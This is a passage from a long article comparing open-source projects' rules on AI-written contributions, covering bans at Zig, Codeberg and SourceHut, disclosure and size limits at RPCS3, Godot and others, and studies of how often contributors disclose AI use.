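Tsirkin's answer is reasonable for code that could hardly exist anywhere else. It works less well for a standard algorithm or a driver for common hardware, since similar code may well be in the training data. Maydell's objection still applies to those cases, and any maintainer who wants to add an exception to a copyright rule will have to address it.

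The developers also disagreed about documentation. A legal problem there would be easy to undo, but Maydell pointed out that code has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers check documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, which is lost when a model derives it from the code. Tsirkin valued the help AI gives non-native English speakers. Maydell accepted AI for correcting grammar or translating a person's own text, but not for drafting from scratch.

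Contributors would mark their patches with a line beginning "AI-used-for:", followed by "code", "tests", "docs" or "research". The line is mainly for reviewers and is an incomplete record of provenance. Contributors need not name the model, so if one model turned out to copy heavily, QEMU could not identify the patches that came from it. They are also told not to add the line for autocomplete, although a completion tool can reproduce licensed code too.

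In December 2026 QEMU's developers adopted a limited version of this approach, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit AI code if they mark it with "AI-used-for:" and take responsibility for it. The permission does not cover large changes. The developers had not reached a consensus on those and postponed a decision. The rules are in the project's AGENTS.md file.

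QEMU's rules on communication are now stricter than its rules on code. Only a person may write to maintainers, send pull requests, open issues or post to the mailing lists. People may use AI to correct their own text and may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. This seems to narrow what QEMU allowed in September, when Bennée said that the project did not ban language models in its bug tracker, but asked reporters to disclose when they had used one and to shorten the text. One report had run to nearly 4,000 words. Bennée also invited people who had automated their search for bugs to send a patch as well, and warned that a sprawling patch might mean the model had misunderstood the code. Under the ban then in force, QEMU would have had to decline any such patch written by a model.

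## Banning AI code to protect reviewers and newcomers: Zig and Codeberg

The developers of Zig, a low-level programming language, ban AI code mainly because reviewing it takes up their time and teaches newcomers nothing. Their argument has little to do with copyright, so they would refuse an AI-written patch even if it had no legal problems. Codeberg, which hosts Zig's code, excludes projects written mostly by AI for some of the same reasons, but as a host it pays for storage and computing time and does not review the code.

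### What Zig's rule covers

At the end of April 2026, Zig's rule banned language models for issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, including for translation, according to the text quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). People who were not comfortable in English could post in their own language and let readers choose a translation tool.

By July the rule was longer. Zig's *Code of Conduct* excluded:

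- code or prose from a language model, including paraphrases of it
- editing with a model, even to correct spelling or grammar
- translation with a model
- the results of brainstorming with a model, even if the person writes them up unaided
- using a model to find bugs
- talking about using chatbots

The rule applies only to Zig's organisation on Codeberg, its IRC channel and its development chat. Anyone may start a Zig community with different rules. The document forbids members from publicly accusing each other of breaking the rule. Complaints go to Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, or to Loris Cro, who looks after the community for the Zig Software Foundation.

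The longer list settles a question raised in the spring on the Ziggit forum, in a discussion titled *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* after an essay by Cro. One participant called the policy vague and asked whether it covered code that a model had only audited, or ideas that came out of a chat with one. A member of the Zig team replied that exploring a problem with a model would not instantly taint a mature engineer's reasoning, but that anyone who presented its output as an authority, or as their own opinion, would be banned at once. The July wording is clearer and stricter, but much of it depends on voluntary compliance because maintainers have no way to check it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then writes the comment alone leaves no trace.

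### Contributor poker

Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, writes that maintainers often spend more effort getting a pull request into shape than they would writing the change themselves. Zig's reviewers help newcomers anyway, because most of a contributor's value to a project comes later, when the person knows the code and has earned the team's trust. Reviewing a first pull request is therefore a bet on the person who sent it. Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the saying that in poker you play the person, not the cards. Two of the bets that succeeded were on Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig compile the Windows files that give a program its icon, and Frank Denis, who worked on the cryptography in Zig's standard library.

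On this view, even a good patch can be a loss if a model wrote it and the sender learned nothing, because the reviewers haven't gained a future colleague. Zig also expects contributors to answer for their code for some time after the merge, which is hard for someone who never understood it.

The bet matters more because Zig can't review everything. Some good pull requests have waited so long that their contributors may have lost interest. In an interview, *Zig 2026* (2026), Kelley counted more than 200 open pull requests, for a team with about five full-time contractors. The AI contributions Cro describes include patches that did not compile and first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Others looked fine until discussion showed that the contributor was passing on a model's mistakes, sometimes after denying having used AI. Cro regards these cases as misuse of the tool and accepts that a valid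 contributor could use a model. But with so many other newcomers waiting, Cro thinks it would be irrational for Zig to bet on that person.

Kelley goes further and says that AI users are always passing contributors who will never join the core team. Like the Godot Foundation, Kelley values review because it teaches newcomers. Teaching is the main purpose of review at Zig, and the Zig foundation's mission includes educating students. Kelley also finds a total ban easier to enforce, because otherwise Kelley would have to judge which AI pull requests were good enough to accept.

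The reviewers' experience is weak evidence about careful AI users. Anyone who read the ban and obeyed it didn't submit AI-written code, so the reviewers caught only people who had missed the rule or ignored it.

Cro (2026) is milder about Zig Days, meetups where people spend a day programming together and there is no queue of contributions to review. *About LLMs at Zig Days* advises attendees to write code by hand and to put their questions to someone in the room, but it recommends that organisers avoid extreme measures, such as forbidding all talk of language models, unless they feel very strongly. Learning matters at least as much at these meetups as in code review, but nobody there is using up a maintainer's time. This suggests that the ban depends more on scarce review time than on teaching.

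### A worked example

Neither Cro nor Kelley says how many newcomers stay. Zig's release notes for one version list 647 commits from 162 contributors over five months, an average of four each. Core developers probably made many of those commits, which would leave very few for most of the others. These figures fit the idea that regular contributors are rare, but they don't show what share of newcomers stay.

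In this invented example, a first pull request takes 2 hours to review, the patch saves the maintainers no work, and each newcomer who becomes a regular contributor later saves them 100 hours. Reviewing 100 first pull requests then takes 200 hours, so the project breaks even if 2 of the 100 newcomers become regular contributors. The break-even share is the review time per pull request divided by the hours each regular contributor saves, or 2 ÷ 100 = 2%.

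| 100 first pull requests from | Number who stay | Hours of review | Hours saved later | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers at the break-even rate | 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Newcomers who write their own code | 5 | 200 | 500 | +300 |
| AI users, if they rarely stay | 1 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| AI users, if they stay as often as others | 5 | 200 | 500 | +300 |

The result depends mostly on how often AI users stay. If they stay as often as everyone else, a ban would shorten an overlong queue no better than choosing pull requests at random, and a project with time to spare would lose 300 hours for every 100 newcomers it turned away.

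A ban can make sense even if AI users' pull requests are worth reviewing. Suppose 3 in 100 of these users stay, so that reviewing their pull requests gains the project 100 hours. A team with only 200 hours for reviews should still spend those hours on newcomers who write their own code, because that gains 300 hours. Cro makes this comparison, which applies only when there are enough other newcomers to fill the reviewers' time. It doesn't apply to the maintainer of a small library who gets three pull requests a month.

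The result also depends on review time. At 300 lines an hour, again an illustrative pace, a 10,000-line pull request takes about 33 hours to read, and a third of the people who send one would have to stay to make up for that time. But a size limit would keep out those pull requests without anyone having to ask who wrote them.

The case for a ban is strongest if the patch itself is worth nothing. If the patch saves the maintainers 5 hours of work and takes 2 to review, the project gains 3 hours even if the sender never returns. Willison argues that reviewing even a perfect AI pull request doesn't help Zig gain trustworthy contributors. That may be true, but the project still gets the patch. Willison also mentions the idea that a maintainer could ask a model for the same change directly, which lowers the patch's value. If that took half an hour, the sender's patch would save half an hour instead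 of 5 hours.

### The Bun fork

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was perhaps the best-known software written in Zig. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Bun's developers rely heavily on AI. They maintained their own copy of Zig, known as a fork, and reported in spring 2026 that a change to its compiler let them compile Bun four times as fast. They did not plan to offer the change to Zig, citing its ban on AI-written code.

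In another Ziggit discussion, *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a Zig core contributor said the team would not have wanted Bun's change even without the ban. Part of the change made the compiler analyse different pieces of a program at the same time. Zig's developers had long planned to do this, but the compiler's behaviour used to depend on the order in which it analysed the pieces. They changed the language's rules in version 0.16.0 to fix this. Bun's fork lacked those changes, so the same program might compile on one attempt and fail on the next.

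The rest of the change split up the work that Zig hands to LLVM, an outside toolkit that produces machine code. The core contributor had no objection in principle, but LLVM's speed limits the possible gain, and Zig's developers preferred to work on replacing it. With their replacement, a full build of the Zig compiler took 31 seconds instead of about two minutes, also close to a fourfold improvement. Rebuilding after a small edit took less than 0.4 seconds.

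Those timings are for Zig's compiler, not for Bun. *Buz*, an experimental fork of the Zig version of Bun, follows Zig's latest code and advertises rebuilds in under a second, which suggests the approach may work for Bun too. The ban is therefore probably not the reason Zig lacks this patch, although it may have prevented a review that could have helped Bun's developers find and fix the ordering problem.

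The case is also a poor test of contributor poker, which concerns strangers, because the Zig community already knew Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. Kelley (2026) recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner joined about five years earlier as a beginner, tried many things with mediocre results, and learned a great deal.

Bun has since left Zig, but the evidence that the AI ban drove it away is weak. Its developers merged a version in another language, Rust, on 14 May 2026, after coding agents had translated 535,496 lines in 11 days (*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust*, 2026). A daily.dev summary of an earlier news story lists friction over the ban as part of the motive. Sumner, whom Willison (2026) quotes, instead blames crashes that came from mixing automatic and manual memory management, and adds "I don't blame Zig for that".

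### Objections to Zig's ban

A participant in the Ziggit discussion of Cro's essay objected that a blanket ban shuts out experienced developers who use AI responsibly. One such developer is Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote the terminal program Ghostty in Zig and uses AI heavily. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, published in June 2026, Hashimoto (2026) praised Zig's way of developing contributors, though he did not fully agree with it. He pledged $200,000 a year for two years, and each year's payment equals about 30% of the foundation's 2024 income. The ban has evidently not turned every AI user against Zig, though donating money is different from contributing code.

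The Zig team concedes that someone who uses a model could be an amazing contributor, but says it cannot spare the time to find out while more promising people wait. AI users can still contribute if they write the code themselves.

The same participant suggested exempting contributors who had already earned the team's trust. The contributor poker argument doesn't rule this out, because the team has already bet on these people and won. But team members also believe that relying on a model weakens a person's understanding of a problem, and Kelley doesn't want to decide which AI code is acceptable. Both objections are weaker for someone whose judgement the team has seen for years.

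Team members have also discussed letting people contribute only by invitation. One replied that this would reduce the number of pull requests, but that Zig would still want to review the ones written without AI first. The same member said it would be a bad sign if the project stopped being open to newcomers. In the interview, Kelley seemed more willing to restrict contributions. He said that the flow of AI submissions was relentless and that Zig might need a stronger filter on who could contribute. A strict filter would protect reviewers, but it would also keep out some of the unknown newcomers Zig is trying to make room for.

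Another objection is that the rule excludes people who need help with English. Zig's rule already lets them write in their own language, which keeps the original words available, so a reader who doubts a translation can try another tool. But each reader has to translate the post, and the newcomer must still understand replies in English. People who write English with difficulty also can't use a model just to correct their grammar, which QEMU's December rule allows.

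The hardest objection to answer is that a ban deters honest people while others use AI secretly. Kelley admits that some AI code has probably got into Zig. Cro replies that the difficulty of recognising AI code is beside the point, because the aim is to choose contributors who are good bets, not to catch every violation.

Whether that reply works depends on how many of the people a ban deters would have stayed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project receives 100 first pull requests, 50 from AI users, none of whom stay, and 50 from other newcomers, 2 of whom do. Without a ban the project breaks even, as before. If a ban persuades 30 of the AI users not to submit, the reviewers save 60 hours and the project loses no regular contributors, even though the other 20 hide their AI use. But if those 30 would have stayed at the same 4% rate as the other newcomers, the project loses an average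 of 1.2 regular contributors, worth 120 hours, to save 60. People who obey a rule they could easily break are probably more trustworthy than people who don't, so the second case deserves more attention than Cro gives it.

A participant on Ziggit described reviewers growing suspicious of certain punctuation, tests that seem too thorough and comments that are too articulate. According to the Zig team member, suspicion of AI use is enough for the team to close a pull request and ban its author from the repository. A newcomer who wrote every line could therefore lose the chance to contribute, which would also be a lost bet in contributor poker.

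### Codeberg's vote

Codeberg is run by an association whose members vote on its rules. In a two-week ballot that closed on 22 July 2026, they voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to exclude "vibe-coded" projects, which people build by prompting a model and accepting what it produces. About half of the active members voted, so roughly a third of all active members supported the change. Members also approved a promise that Codeberg would not train language models on its users' code.

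In *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, a post on Codeberg's blog, Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) explain the decision largely on financial grounds. A type of drive that Codeberg had bought for €700 some years earlier now cost €3,700, a rise they attribute to demand from AI companies. Meanwhile, some projects with a single developer and almost no users consumed at least as much storage and automated testing as some of the site's largest communities. Codeberg runs on donations, and they did not think it reasonable to spend them on "large ghost projects". They also complain about the load from programs that collect code to train models, although excluding AI-written projects will not stop those programs.

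The rest of their case resembles Cro's. They argue that people who can generate a tool for themselves have less reason to improve a shared one, which leads to more unmaintained code. They also write that trust suffers because some people hide their use of AI and others are falsely accused of it.

Codeberg gives different reasons for its ban. The new clause in its terms of use forbids users to share projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, because such projects have unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. Borisov points out in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause makes no exception for human-reviewed code, and that Codeberg has not explained how it will interpret "mostly".

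### Judging "mostly"

The informal guidelines that Codeberg published with the result are more useful than the clause. They sort projects roughly as follows:

- **Unlikely to be affected.** Projects with an active community or a substantial history from before language models, and those whose maintainers accepted AI contributions from others but do not otherwise use AI heavily.
- **Discouraged but probably tolerated.** Small experiments that use few resources, and scripts too specialised to attract a community anyway.
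- **Possibly no longer welcome.** Projects that agents create autonomously or that people write and maintain with heavy use of AI, projects that use far more resources than their developers could have needed working by hand, and tools closely tied to language models.

Moderators can check several of these points, such as a project's age, number of contributors and storage use, without knowing who wrote any particular line. Codeberg does not plan to delete projects en masse or put much effort into scanning for AI code. Participants in a Ziggit discussion, *Codeberg new LLM policy*, expected Codeberg to act mainly on user reports, and one saw the rule chiefly as grounds for removing projects that cause trouble.

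These signs are only loosely related to what the clause forbids. A project written entirely by a model could pass if it attracted an active community, and a lone programmer who writes everything by hand but runs many automated tests might appear to violate the clause.

In *Codeberg Divides*, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher (2026) wanted a rule that users could predict. He could not say what percentage of a recent project was AI-written, and he expected the vague wording to drive moderate users away. He suggested that Codeberg either forbid AI altogether or, if the problem was spam and excessive resource use, make rules about those. Limits on storage and testing would control the costs without anyone having to ask about AI. They would not address the worry about generated code that nobody maintains, because most of it takes up little space.

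There is little evidence yet of how many projects will leave Codeberg. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that the developers of the browser Helium removed their copies from Codeberg in August. But Codeberg had also just banned cryptocurrency projects, so the AI rule was not the only change.

Codeberg's guidelines help Zig most by listing users who send AI contributions to projects that forbid them among those who may no longer be welcome on the site. Someone who ignores Zig's ban therefore risks trouble with all of Codeberg, not just Zig.

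SourceHut, a smaller host, soon took the harder line that Ronacher had described. On 27 August it announced that from 10 September new projects could not contain original content written with generative AI, including code, bug reports and emails, and that software with generative AI features was also unwelcome (SourceHut, 2026). Its staff decided this after consulting users. They mention wasted computing time, but their main reasons are political and ethical, above all AI's effect on the climate. People may still use a model privately to review their work or answer questions, provided they write what they publish.

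SourceHut avoids the problem of "mostly" by forbidding any AI-written original content, but it relies on honesty even more openly than Codeberg does. Its staff will not run detection tools or look for hidden AI use, though they will suspend users they catch lying about it. Existing projects can keep their older AI code if they adopt a matching policy for future work. Because the ban covers only original content, users can still host copies of software from elsewhere. A Linux developer can keep a personal copy of the kernel there and prepare patches in it, but the kernel project could not make SourceHut its main home. A maintainer on SourceHut who wants to accept AI code, even when contributors disclose it, has to move the project to another host.

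## Requiring disclosure and limiting AI use: RPCS3, Godot and others

Disclosure rules rely on contributors' honesty as much as bans do, but contributors have less to lose by admitting that they used AI. The effect of a disclosure rule also depends heavily on its wording. RPCS3's developers wrote a narrower rule than their public warnings suggested, while Godot's developers require disclosure and also set limits that keep out most AI code.

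### Why RPCS3's developers wrote a rule

By spring 2026 the developers of RPCS3, the PlayStation 3 emulator, were getting more and more AI-written pull requests, especially for the macOS version. Most of the team don't use macOS, and one member does most of the testing on Apple computers, according to PC Gamer's *Popular PlayStation emulator clamps down on AI submissions*. The developers merged a few changes that broke working features and had to revert them.

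Reviewers cannot tell from reading code whether a game still runs on a Mac. Untested model output therefore adds to the work of the one tester, which contributors could reduce by trying the code themselves. The developers were complaining at least as much about the lack of testing as about AI.

RPCS3's developers first asked people on X to stop sending AI slop and warned that they would start banning anyone who did so without disclosing it. Time Extension's *Learn How To Code* reports that they updated the project's guidelines shortly afterwards.

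### What RPCS3's rule covers

RPCS3's AI rule is a short passage in its README, the file GitHub displays on a project's front page. It permits AI "for research and reverse engineering purposes". Reverse engineering means working out how a closed system behaves, which is much of the work of writing an emulator. Contributors must "fully own and understand" all the code they submit.

Communication with the team must come from the human contributor, not from "an AI agent acting autonomously". This includes code and code comments as well as comments on GitHub. The developers explain that untested slop wastes their time and that some of it has broken features for all users. They warn that they will ban people for repeated violations.

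The disclosure requirement applies to pull requests "opened by AI agents or automated tools". The description must state which parts AI generated and what testing or review a human did before submission. Maintainers may close a pull request without review if this information is missing.

Someone who copies code from a chatbot and opens the pull request by hand therefore has no duty to disclose this, even if the model wrote every line. Whether that person may submit the code at all is unclear, because the list of permitted uses omits coding, yet the disclosure requirement implies that some pull requests will contain AI-generated parts. Agents may apparently open pull requests too, but code must not come from an agent acting autonomously, so the developers presumably mean agents working under a person's direction.

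On social media, the developers announced a broader rule than the README's. They threatened to ban people for any undisclosed AI slop, and added, "We won't ban if disclosed, except for abuse cases". They gave the example of sending many random changes to see which ones pass review. A contributor who had read only the README could follow its disclosure requirement and still risk a ban. The broader rule suits the project's problem better, because an untested change does the same damage whether a person or an agent opened the pull request. The developers could make the two rules match by requiring disclosure for every pull request that contains AI code.

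PPSSPP, an emulator for Sony's PSP handheld, adopted a shorter version of RPCS3's policy on 11 May 2026, which its developers call "slightly more permissive". PPSSPP's *AI policy for development* (2026) adds "coding" to the permitted uses, which settles the main question that RPCS3's text leaves open. It also omits the paragraph about slop and bans. Maintainers promise to leave a comment when they close a pull request over a missing disclosure, so that someone who forgot has a chance to add it. But PPSSPP's developers copied the disclosure requirement unchanged, including its gap.

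### When contributors must disclose

Most disclosure rules depend on whether or how much a contributor used AI, not on who opened the pull request. The simplest rules require contributors to disclose any use. RustPython, a version of Python written in the Rust language, requires them to disclose "All AI usage in any form" (quoted by Hora and colleagues). The game engine Bevy's rule has the same threshold and also covers how the contributor used AI. Under these rules, contributors don't have to judge how much AI use is enough to disclose, and can't justify leaving it out by saying the help seemed minor.

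Taken literally, "any use" includes asking a chatbot what an error message means. Many contributors will ignore the rule in such cases. If they all obeyed it, so many pull requests would include a disclosure that reviewers would learn little from it. Some projects therefore exempt minor uses. Drupal, a content-management system, does not require contributors to disclose single-line completion or basic syntax fixes.

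The other common rule requires disclosure only when AI use is significant. Contributors to Actual Budget, a personal-finance app, must disclose if AI generated "a significant portion" of an issue, a pull request or its code. This avoids trivial disclosures but leaves contributors to decide what is significant, and those who rely most on a model may be the worst judges of that.

The *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* of Fedora, a Linux distribution, requires contributors to disclose AI use when the significant part of their work comes from a tool "without changes". They should disclose other uses where that might be useful, and they don't have to mention routine help with grammar and spelling. Someone could avoid the strict requirement by renaming a few variables in a model's output. The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, a 3D graphics program, has almost the same structure but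 leaves out "without changes" and also covers descriptions and comments. Blender's wording is better for a maintainer who wants to know where code came from, because light editing doesn't change that.

### Where the disclosure goes

Hora and colleagues counted 105 instructions in project policies on where to disclose AI use. Of these, 68 (64.7%) specify the pull request description and 28 (26.7%) the commit message. The other nine specify issue descriptions, comments or, in one case, a comment in the code. The percentages are not shares of policies, since one policy can specify two places. Since 137 policies require disclosure, at least 32 of them don't specify where to put it.

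Reviewers usually read the pull request description first, so it is the best place for anything that should affect the review. But the description stays on the hosting site, while a commit message is part of the project's history and moves with the code. A maintainer who needs to find AI code years later, perhaps after a copyright complaint or a move to another host, can search the commit messages. This is easier if contributors use a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the message.

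FreeCAD, a design program, and Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, ask for disclosure in both places. Nextcloud's contributors add an "Assisted-by" trailer, as Linux kernel contributors have done, to each commit with AI-assisted content. Maintainers who want a lasting record also have to keep these lines when they combine a pull request's commits into one, which many projects do before merging.

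### What the disclosure contains

Policies differ even more on what contributors should write. Hora and colleagues found 122 requirements about content:

| Required content | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description of how the contributor used AI | 56 | 46.0% |
| Name of the AI agent | 40 | 32.8% |
| Extent of AI use | 16 | 13.0% |
| Model version | 9 | 7.4% |
| The AI-generated code | 1 | 0.8% |

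Explaining how much AI was used and how helps reviewers see which parts need the closest reading. The tool's name helps them little during review, though it could be useful later if one model turned out to make a particular kind of mistake.

This count has no separate category for testing, although RPCS3's experience suggests that a short-handed team may need it most. Testing is also the easiest part of a disclosure to check, because a maintainer can ask for the test output or run the same test. There is no comparable way to confirm that a model wrote 30 lines and not 60.

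Some projects ask contributors to disclose their AI use on a three-level scale instead of describing it in their own words. These include PicoClaw, an AI assistant that its developers built largely with AI; Kornia, a computer-vision library; and shap, a library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models.

| Project | Least AI | Middle level | Most AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw | The contributor led, and AI gave suggestions or nothing | AI wrote a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly | AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it |
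| Kornia | No AI | AI helped, for example with completion, refactoring or drafts | An agent produced most of the code or the pull request |
| shap | Claude gave advice, and the user wrote the code | Claude wrote the code under the user's direction | Claude wrote the code independently |

Disclosure scales are quick to fill in and easy to count, but they lose detail. PicoClaw's lowest level covers both no AI and some AI, so a maintainer can't use it to find purely human work. Kornia separates the two, but its middle level covers everything from one completed line to a drafted function. Its maintainers admit that the boundary between "assisted" and "generated" is fuzzy, and they promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. Without that promise, a contributor who feared a penalty over a borderline choice would be safer claiming to have used no AI.

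The shap scale is part of an instruction file for Claude, which records who wrote what as it works. Contributors don't have to reconstruct this afterwards, but the record omits any help they got from other tools.

Projects also differ on whether a commit may name an AI tool as co-author. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line by default. Apache Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, accepts that line as disclosure. RustPython forbids it and requires an "Assisted-by" line with the names of the agent and the model. Bevy allows only humans as authors or co-authors. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for web requests, tell contributors to remove AI co-author lines and "take full ownership of every line".

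The usual reason for such rules is that a co-author shares credit and responsibility for the code, and a model can't be held responsible. RustPython's version keeps the record of AI use under a more accurate label. The Requests rule makes it clear who is responsible but removes that record, often without a replacement. Contributors who keep their agent's default settings will satisfy Kafka's rule and break the other three, probably without noticing.

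### Godot's limits on AI-written code

Godot's maintainers limit what AI may write as well as requiring disclosure, because disclosure does not reduce AI use. In July 2026, Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI and prohibited contributions "made entirely by AI". Contributors had to disclose which parts they had not fully written themselves, except for single-line completions. A contributor who changed a few lines of an AI-generated patch could argue that it was not made entirely by AI.

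The stricter policy that the Godot Foundation announced on 30 June rules out that argument. It forbids autonomous agents and vibe coding, which already led to an automatic ban from Godot's GitHub repository, as well as using AI to generate "substantial pieces of code". Contributors may still use AI for what the foundation calls "menial things", such as code completion, search patterns, and find and replace. They must disclose any use of AI to write code in the pull request discussion.

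By August, according to Hora and colleagues, the guidelines defined "substantial" code as code that could harm the engine's quality or make it harder to maintain. Maintainers judge this by the amount of code, its complexity, the contributor's experience with Godot, the part of the engine it affects and the risk of merging it. They presume anything under 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown".

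The line count is therefore only a starting point for judging whether a change is substantial. Ten lines that change how the engine manages memory could be substantial, while a longer stretch of repetitive code might not be. The same patch could also be acceptable from a veteran but not from a newcomer. That is reasonable if maintainers are worried about whether the contributor can fix the code later, but newcomers then cannot tell in advance how maintainers will treat their work.

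The threshold needs revision before other projects copy it. Godot's text calls changes of "15 lines or less" generally trivial but then applies the presumption only to those under 15, so the status of exactly 15 lines is unclear. It also states that such small changes cannot be the subject of copyright, which is a rule of thumb, not a legal test. A contributor could also split a 60-line AI patch into five pull requests of 12 lines each, and the July guidelines encouraged people to divide a pull request whenever they could without breaking anything. Maintainers who noticed could still treat the pieces as one change, since the definition lets them consider the overall risk.

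Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) describes the rest of Godot's current page. Contributors can use code completion if the result matches what they would have typed by hand. Only the contributor knows whether it does, so the rule depends on contributors' honesty. Maintainers do not have to review AI-assisted pull requests, and they may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly send low-effort work.

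GameMaker, a commercial game engine whose users can read and modify some of its source code, adopted Godot's guidelines on 1 December 2026. Kerr (2026), in *GameMaker adopts Godot's AI-assisted contribution guidelines*, describes this as restricting AI without banning it outright. GameMaker's announcement includes the 15-line threshold, and counts exactly 15 lines as trivial, but does not mention disclosure. That omission weakens the threshold, because a reviewer of a 40-line patch cannot tell how many lines came from a model unless the contributor explains.

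### One disclosure under three rules

Suppose a contributor has fixed a crash with the help of a coding agent, opened the pull request by hand, and put this in the description:

> Claude Code wrote about 30 of the 45 changed lines, all in the function that reads the file header. I chose the approach, rewrote the error handling and wrote the tests myself. I ran the full test suite on macOS and Windows and opened the file that used to cause the crash. I have not tested on Linux.

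| Project | Is the disclosure sufficient? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| RPCS3 | Yes. It identifies the AI-written part and the human testing. | The contributor must still be able to explain the code. |
| Godot | Yes. It identifies the part that the contributor did not fully write. | Maintainers may refuse the change, because 30 AI-written lines are above the threshold. |
| RustPython | Only in part. It names the tool and the extent of its use, but only in the description. | The commit message needs the same information and an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model. |

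The note goes beyond what RPCS3's README strictly requires, since a person opened the pull request. Godot can refuse a change because of an accurate disclosure.

A stock sentence would do worse. Wagtail's *Guidance for AI-led contributions*, from another content-management system, suggests stating that the pull request includes code written with AI assistance, and adding "This code was reviewed and verified by me". This wording is easy to copy and makes the contributor vouch for the work, but it doesn't name the tool, identify the AI-written part or describe any tests, so it wouldn't meet the requirements of any of the three projects. Someone who had checked nothing could also paste it in without inventing any details.

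### Why contributors stay silent

Contributors have an obvious reason not to disclose AI use, because reviewers trust AI code less. Rémi Verschelde, a veteran Godot maintainer, admitted in June 2026 that he and his colleagues lose trust almost automatically when someone discloses it. Outlook Respawn reports that 47 of about 3,700 merged pull requests in Godot, or 1.27%, carried an AI disclosure. This figure doesn't measure how many of the others contained AI code. Godot discouraged AI at the time, so some contributors will have avoided it and others may have hidden it. The figure also excludes pull requests that maintainers rejected.

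Two studies have looked at disclosure across many projects. Kraishan (2025) argues in *The AI Attribution Paradox* that developers face opposing pressures because their communities value openness but may react badly to AI code. Kraishan searched GitHub for commits from January 2023 to December 2025 whose messages named any of eight AI tools or contained phrases such as "ai generated". The search covered projects created before 2023 with at least 100 stars and 10 recent commits, and it found 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories.

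Only 29.5% of these commits explicitly credited a tool with some of the work. The rate was 80.5% for commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% for those that mentioned Copilot. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025. Commits that explicitly credited a tool received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but the tone of the comments stayed neutral.

Kraishan also reports AI use in 95.2% of the commits. Kraishan found the commits by searching for AI terms, so nearly all of them were bound to involve AI, and the figure doesn't measure how common AI use is. For the same reason, 29.5% is not the share of AI users who disclose. The sample leaves out people who used AI and never mentioned it, and if there are many of them, the true disclosure rate must be lower.

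The gap in disclosure between Claude and Copilot probably has more to do with the tools' defaults than with their users' honesty. Some agents sign their commits by default, whereas users of a completion tool have to add a disclosure themselves. The spread of such agents during 2025 could also explain much of the rise that Kraishan attributes to changing norms. Maintainers who want more disclosure may therefore get more of it by accepting the line that agents already add than by appealing to contributors' consciences.

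The finding about reactions is more encouraging, since extra questions without hostility are roughly what a disclosure rule is meant to produce. But GitHub's commit search covers only a project's main branch, so the sample largely misses changes that maintainers rejected, where hostility would be most likely. Kraishan also compared commits that may have differed in other ways, such as size. The developer's choice of tool predicted the response 20 to 30 times more strongly than explicit credit did.

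The earlier study, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), looked for admissions of AI use within the projects. The researchers began with 258,216 repositories in five programming languages and dropped small, inactive and unlicensed ones, which left 14,785 in February 2024. They searched their code comments, documentation and commit messages for mentions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and read all 3,004 matches to remove irrelevant ones, such as code that only connects to ChatGPT.

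They kept 1,292 mentions from 156 repositories, about 1% of those searched. Even that number overstates the amount of disclosure. One project, the web interface of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap, accounted for 1,008 mentions because its developers let Copilot write pull request descriptions that ended up in commit messages. The other 284 included policy statements as well as admissions of AI use.

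Some of the admissions were warnings to later readers of the code. One developer had disabled some generated code and left the note "do not trust GitHub Copilot", because it might get the vertical axis wrong. In 13 cases developers later changed AI-written code, and nine of those changes fixed bugs. Developers evidently volunteer this information when it will save a colleague trouble.

Both samples end before most projects had a rule on AI, so they show what people disclosed voluntarily and not how many would obey a rule requiring disclosure. The oldest data, from February 2024, also predate the coding agents that now leave their own traces.

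### Whether disclosure burdens honest contributors

The main objection to disclosure rules is that they penalise honesty. A contributor who admits to using AI gets more questions and less trust than one who says nothing. Bevy's maintainers reached this conclusion after trying a ban on AI-generated contributions. They could rarely prove that someone had used AI, so they mostly caught people who admitted it. They write that "what we were punishing was disclosure, not use", and that the ban did not save them any time.

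Bevy's experience is a stronger argument against bans than against disclosure rules, because contributors who admit to using AI under a ban are certain to be refused. Under a disclosure rule, admitting it can still put them at a disadvantage. Bevy now accepts some AI-assisted code and forbids unconstructive negative reactions to people who disclose it. But Bevy's contributors and Godot's maintainers may decline to review AI-assisted work, so a person who discloses could wait longer for a reviewer. This freedom protects volunteers who object to AI, but it also gives contributors a reason not to disclose.

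Maintainers can also penalize contributors for not disclosing AI use. At Linebender, which develops graphics libraries in Rust, contributors should disclose AI use ahead of time, and reviewers think worse of anyone who admits it only when asked. The developers of Deno, which like Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, promise no penalty for using AI but reject pull requests if they suspect that someone has hidden it. This policy discourages concealment, but people who used no AI could have their pull requests rejected by mistake.

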